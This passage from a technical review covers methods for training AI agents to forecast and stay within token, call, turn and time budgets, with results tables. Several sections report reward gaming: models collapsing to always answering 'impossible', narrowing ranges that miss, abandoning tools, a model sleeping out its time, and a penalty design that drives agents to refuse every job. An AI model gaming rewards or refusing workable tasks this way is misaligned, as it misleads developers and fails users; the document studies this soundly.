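Published numbers can also go out of date. In the Model Context Protocol draft, a server states how long a client may reuse its list of tools, such as an hour, but a price in the list could change within that time. The server can also mark its list as private to one customer, so the list could include that customer's own limits. Anything that changes within minutes, such as the remaining allowance, is better sent with each response.

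The context window limits how much of this information the model can read. If the limits for one tool take 120 tokens, including them for all 921 tools in Alibaba's Security Center would take about 110,000 tokens. When code makes the comparison, the harness can read the record without adding it to the model's context. The model needs the figures only for the few tools it is choosing between.

The hardest number to publish is how much of a tool a new task will need. A provider knows the price of a request but not how many requests the agent will make. For the customer list, the number of records gives a good first estimate. In the travel study, the programs could report the likely cost of a trip because they specialise in trips and have price data. A software repair has no similar count or price data, so the harness can use logs of similar repairs, as TokenCast does, or the agent's own forecast.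 But agents often forecast too few tokens, so code that correctly compares a forecast with the budget can still approve a plan that will run out of tokens.

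## Training agents to judge amounts

Better forecasts would make those checks more reliable, and finished runs provide the data to train them. A run's log records how much more the agent used after each turn, so a program can score any estimate without human grading. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to predict the remaining length after every token it writes.

Developers can use such examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answers, or for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either way, the logs have to match how the agent works now. If a developer later trains the agent to write less, answers based on the old logs will be wrong.

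### Teaching a model to give ranges

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to estimate how many more tokens it would need to finish a Sokoban puzzle. The puzzles were easier than in their main test, with one box on a six-by-six grid instead of two on an eight-by-eight grid. The model had to answer before the first move and after every turn. The right answer was "impossible" if the logged run failed or went over 2,500 tokens, and otherwise a range around the number of tokens the run still used. They fine-tuned the model on 794 examples and tested it on 380 others, half of them feasible.

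They tried six widths for the ranges in the training examples and then continued some of the runs with reinforcement learning. A correct answer of "impossible" received a reward of 0.2. A range received 1.8 times its score on the main test, which is higher for narrow ranges and zero for ranges that don't contain the true amount. For example, if 400 tokens remained, a range of 350 to 450 received 1.35.

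| Training | Feasibility accuracy | Hit rate | Median error of the range's midpoint | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.5% | 66% | 0.021 |
| Fine-tuning, ±10% of the true amount | 90.3% | 26.3% | 45% | 0.277 |
| Fine-tuning, ±30% | 91.1% | 37.4% | 54% | 0.210 |
| Fine-tuning, ±100 tokens | 90.0% | 46.8% | 49% | 0.105 |
| Fine-tuning, ±500 tokens | 90.3% | 84.7% | 68% | 0.087 |
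| Fine-tuning, ±1,000 tokens | 90.0% | 89.5% | 170% | 0.087 |
| ±30%, then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 46.8% | 28% | 0.264 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.0% | 0% | none | 0.100 |

The fine-tuned rows show the model after five passes through the examples. Feasibility accuracy was about 90% at every width, but the hit rate depended heavily on the width. With 200 tokens remaining, a target of ±1,000 becomes a range of 1 to 1,200, which contains almost any plausible amount and is little use for planning.

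The paper's abstract describes hit rates as "capping at 47%" after both kinds of training. That figure comes from one puzzle, with one trade-off between range width and accuracy, and a developer who accepts wider ranges can get a much higher hit rate. The midpoint error is better evidence of progress, and reinforcement learning roughly halved it for the ±30% model. On other tasks, the same two-stage training achieved hit rates of 56.7% for tokens in Search-R1 and 78.5% for costs in Warehouse.

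### Why the untrained model collapsed

Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning produced a model that answered "impossible" every time. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model not knowing the format, which it could not learn from rare rewards. The size of the rewards also explains much of it. The untrained model's ranges were so poor that giving one every time would have earned about 0.035 per question, whereas always answering "impossible" earned 0.1. The researchers had set the reward for ranges at up to 1.8 to prevent this, but a model must already give good ranges to earn much of that.

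The collapsed model even scored higher than the model fine-tuned on ±500 tokens, though a user would clearly prefer the fine-tuned model, which was right about feasibility 90% of the time and usually gave a range that contained the true amount.

In another run, reinforcement learning started from a model fine-tuned for three passes on ranges of ±100 tokens. This raised the reward from 0.095 to 0.126 but lowered the hit rate from 52.6% to 13.2%. A 200-token range gets almost no reward when only about 200 tokens remain, so the model increased its reward by giving narrower ranges that missed more often. For an agent that has to decide whether a budget is enough, the reward should penalise a low estimate more than a wide range.

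### What 90% accuracy shows

Lin and colleagues conclude that judging feasibility is a calibration problem, while estimating a range is a reasoning problem. They argue that fine-tuning raised feasibility accuracy easily because the model could already judge feasibility and only needed the right format.

The untrained model scored 25.5% on the balanced test. Random guessing would score 50%, so many of the model's answers were probably unusable. Fixing the format of its answers could account for the rise to 50%, but not for the gains beyond that. The model may already have been able to judge amounts, or it may have learned a new rule from the 794 examples.

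Base rates might also explain the model's accuracy. The prompt states the number of completed turns and the tokens used in each, so the model could learn that runs that reach a certain number of turns usually fail. Knowing only the overall failure rate would not be enough to score 90%, because half of the runs in a balanced test fail. The researchers could test this explanation by training a simple classifier on the turn and token counts alone and comparing its accuracy with the model's.

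The label also doesn't distinguish a budget that is too small from a puzzle the agent can't solve. A run counts as impossible if the agent never solves the puzzle, however many tokens it has left. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner cannot come out again, so a model can sometimes recognise that a puzzle can no longer be solved without estimating any amount. Changing only the budget, as in the threshold test described earlier, would separate the two cases.

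Always answering "impossible" would have worked about as well for another model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B. After training on Sokoban, it had a feasibility accuracy of 78.8%, but none of its ranges contained the true amount. If the reward was the same as above, its average reward of 0.155 came entirely from correct "impossible" answers, which made up about 78% of all its answers. That would mean at least about 78% of the test cases were impossible.

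The claim about reasoning is also uncertain, because in the main runs the researchers trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning first. Its poor ranges therefore do not show how well it could do with reasoning. Some of the error may be unavoidable, because the same puzzle can take different numbers of tokens on different attempts.

Models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when the researchers moved them from one task to another. These figures may overstate what the models had learned about amounts, because in two of the three transfers no range contained the true amount, and the remaining reward again came from answering "impossible". AllocBench's trained model showed a similar weakness when it stopped waiting after mathematical problems replaced coloured balls.

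### Supplying the probabilities separately

A developer can also have a separate program make the estimate and let the model decide how to use it. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) first tested this with a game in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. One of three boxes contains a prize, and the agent can pick a box immediately or check one first. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount γ. The best policy is to pick the box most likely to contain the prize if that probability is above γ, and otherwise to check that box.

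Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.5, picking at once earns 0.6 on average and checking first earns 0.45. If γ is 0.8, checking first earns about 0.74, so it is the better choice.

Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of games when the prompt stated the probabilities and in 23% when it did not. Without the probabilities, the model had no way to know which box was most likely, so its low score isn't evidence of bad reasoning. When it has both numbers, a small model can weigh a penalty against a probability. With extended reasoning turned off, however, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

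Real tasks do not come with probabilities, so Ding and colleagues had to estimate them. For 1,000 factual questions, they asked the model how confident it was and used past results to correct its confidence estimates. This reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. The model then had to decide whether to search before answering. If it has a 30% chance of being right without a search and a 60% chance with one, searching is worthwhile only if the discount for searching leaves more than half of the reward. The correction raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

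In a third task, the model had to write code to read a data file whose format it did not know. It could test the format first or run the code and see if it worked, and the relative penalties for the two varied. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to test first every time, whatever the penalties. When the prompt also included format probabilities that a small program estimated from the file name, the trained model adjusted its choice to the penalties. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for reinforcement learning alone.

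The change in behaviour was therefore larger than the gain. These tasks also penalise checks but don't limit them, so the agent can always make another. They show that a model can use a good estimate, but not that it would notice when a budget is too small.

### Training agents to finish within a limit

Other researchers train the agent that performs the task and reward it for finishing within a limit. The most thorough comparison is by Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps. They limited tokens, calls or turns, and the prompt included the total and remaining amounts at every turn. Each trained model handled only one of these resources.

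Before this training, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within a limit of 36 turns, even though it could see how many turns it had left. Training that rewarded success alone helped, but the agents still often went over the limit. The better budget-based rewards increased both the share of tasks completed within the limit and the share of runs that stayed within it.

| Reward | Success within the limit | Failure within the limit | Any overspending | Average gap to the best reward |
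|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6.0 points |
| Run cut off at the limit | 1 | 0 | cannot happen | 7.6 points |

The last column shows how far success within the limit fell below that of the best of the ten budget-based rewards, averaged over many budgets. The fixed penalty generally kept the most runs within the limit but lost some successes. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes an agent hesitant near the limit. They say that Kimi K3's developers used a penalty of this kind.

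Letting training runs continue past the limit worked better than cutting them off, even though the extra work received no reward. A model can learn from an overlong run that its approach used too much of the resource, which it can't learn from a run that stops at the limit.

The agents also changed their plans to suit the turn limit. With ten turns, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per turn, and with 32 turns it made 1.5 to 1.6. A model trained on success alone made about one call per turn at every limit. The prompt advised all the models to combine calls, but only the budget-trained ones learned to combine more of them when they had fewer turns.

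These gains carried over to limits the models had not seen in training and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. No reward kept every run within its limit, so the researchers say a strict budget still needs a cut-off. Most comparisons rely on a single training run.

In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to use fewer searches than they were allowed. A correct answer earned a bonus based on the share of the search budget left over. The bonus was smaller when fewer of the model's attempts at the same question were right, so the model had more reason to keep searching on hard questions.

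With Qwen3-4B on one set of questions, this raised accuracy from 34.8% to 37.5% and reduced searches per correct answer from 4.4 to 2.9. When the bonus stayed at full strength on every question, accuracy was 35.4%. The agents trained with budgets of up to five searches could still use budgets of six to eight.

Liu and colleagues, who designed the INTENT planner, doubt that training in advance can work when tools and prices keep changing. The results on unfamiliar budgets address only part of this objection, because in both studies every search, call or turn counted as one unit and the agents never had to adapt to a new price.

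### Training against a clock

*Timely Machine* trains a model to finish within a time limit. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that included a timer, then used reinforcement learning. Late answers earned nothing, and wrong answers that arrived on time earned a small fixed amount. Correct ones earned more, plus a bonus proportional to

sin(π/2 × time used / time allowed)

The bonus is 0.71 of its maximum at half the allowed time and 0.99 at 90%, so the model gains little by going past 90%.

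The table shows how often each version finished when it had three-quarters of its usual time, on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and easier mathematics (MATH).

| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuned on timed examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Then trained for accuracy only | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
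| Then trained with the timed reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The timed reward added 6.7 points on AIME, probably only two questions out of 30. Training for accuracy alone undid much of the gain on both sets of mathematics problems, so a developer who teaches a model to account for time may have to keep time as part of the reward in later training.

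The final model checked the timer on every question, whereas the original checked it on 53% to 94%, depending on the subject. Some of the improvement may therefore come from checking the timer more often. Answers that arrived on time were also not always correct. On AIME, the share of answers that arrived on time rose by 23 points, but accuracy rose by less than 7.

### Rewards that backfire

A reward meant to encourage good work can still teach an agent to misjudge or misuse a resource. Researchers have seen this in the model that always answered "impossible" and in agents that learned to use far too many tools or none.

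Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions that needed 3.15 tool calls on average. They report that some reward designs led models to call far too many tools or never give an answer. If a reward counts only how many of the right tools a model has used, extra calls can only raise the score. The researchers therefore also tested rewards that fall when a model makes unnecessary calls.

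The opposite happened in *S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model that can use tools to examine images. Part of its reward was for making few tool calls, and a run with no calls earned all of that part, so the model stopped using tools. The researchers changed this part of the reward to give nothing for zero calls, the full amount for one, and less for each further call. The model began using tools again, but the new reward also favors making one call when a question needs none.

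*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes extra calls only when a run uses over 50% more calls than the reference solution, so a run can use six calls without penalty on a task that needs four. Removing this penalty lowered results by about nine points across three benchmarks. The method works only for training tasks where the developer already knows how many calls are needed.

A more general risk is that agents skip necessary work to appear efficient. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that if a reward penalises only excessive resource use, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up on questions it has not solved. The paper's reward therefore also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that heavy penalties early in training could teach a model to avoid tools before it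 has learned when they help. *SlimSearcher* (2026) rewards efficiency only when the answer is correct, to prevent short, made-up answers.

S1-VL shows that a model can stop using tools entirely to earn a reward, and Lamb and colleagues' fixed penalty led to fewer successes. But the warning about giving up on unsolved questions is an argument about incentives, and the drop in successes may have had other causes.

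*Timely Machine*'s bonus for using more time could teach a model to use up its allowance by waiting after it has found the answer, much as GPT-6 Astra sometimes slept until a requested time was up. This, too, is only a possibility so far. The trained model reasoned for longer when it had more time, as intended, but length alone does not show whether the extra reasoning was useful. In one published example, it solved a problem in 1.36 of its 5.31 seconds and answered immediately, although waiting would have earned a larger bonus.

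### Choosing the penalty

The size of a penalty determines how sure an agent should be before it accepts a job. Suppose it earns 1 for finishing within the limit, loses k for running out and earns nothing for refusing. If its chance of finishing is p, accepting is worthwhile when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k)

With no penalty, the agent should accept every job that has any chance of success. With a penalty of 1, as in Lamb and colleagues' fixed version, it should accept jobs with more than a 50% chance of success. If a user wants at least a 90% chance of finishing, the penalty must be 9.

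Such a large penalty could cause another collapse, in which the agent refuses every job. An untrained agent that finishes 40% of its jobs would lose an average of 5 points for each one it accepted, so it would score much better by refusing them all. A developer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent's estimates improve, or fine-tune the agent on examples of good refusals first.

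The agent also needs to be able to refuse a job before starting it, and the training jobs must include some that cannot be done within the limit. Lamb and colleagues' agents could end a run early, but under eight of the ten budget-based rewards, an early failure earned no more than a late one within the budget. The other two penalized resource use even within the limit, which gave an agent some reason to give up early. None of the ten gave extra reward for telling a user at the start that ten turns would not be enough.
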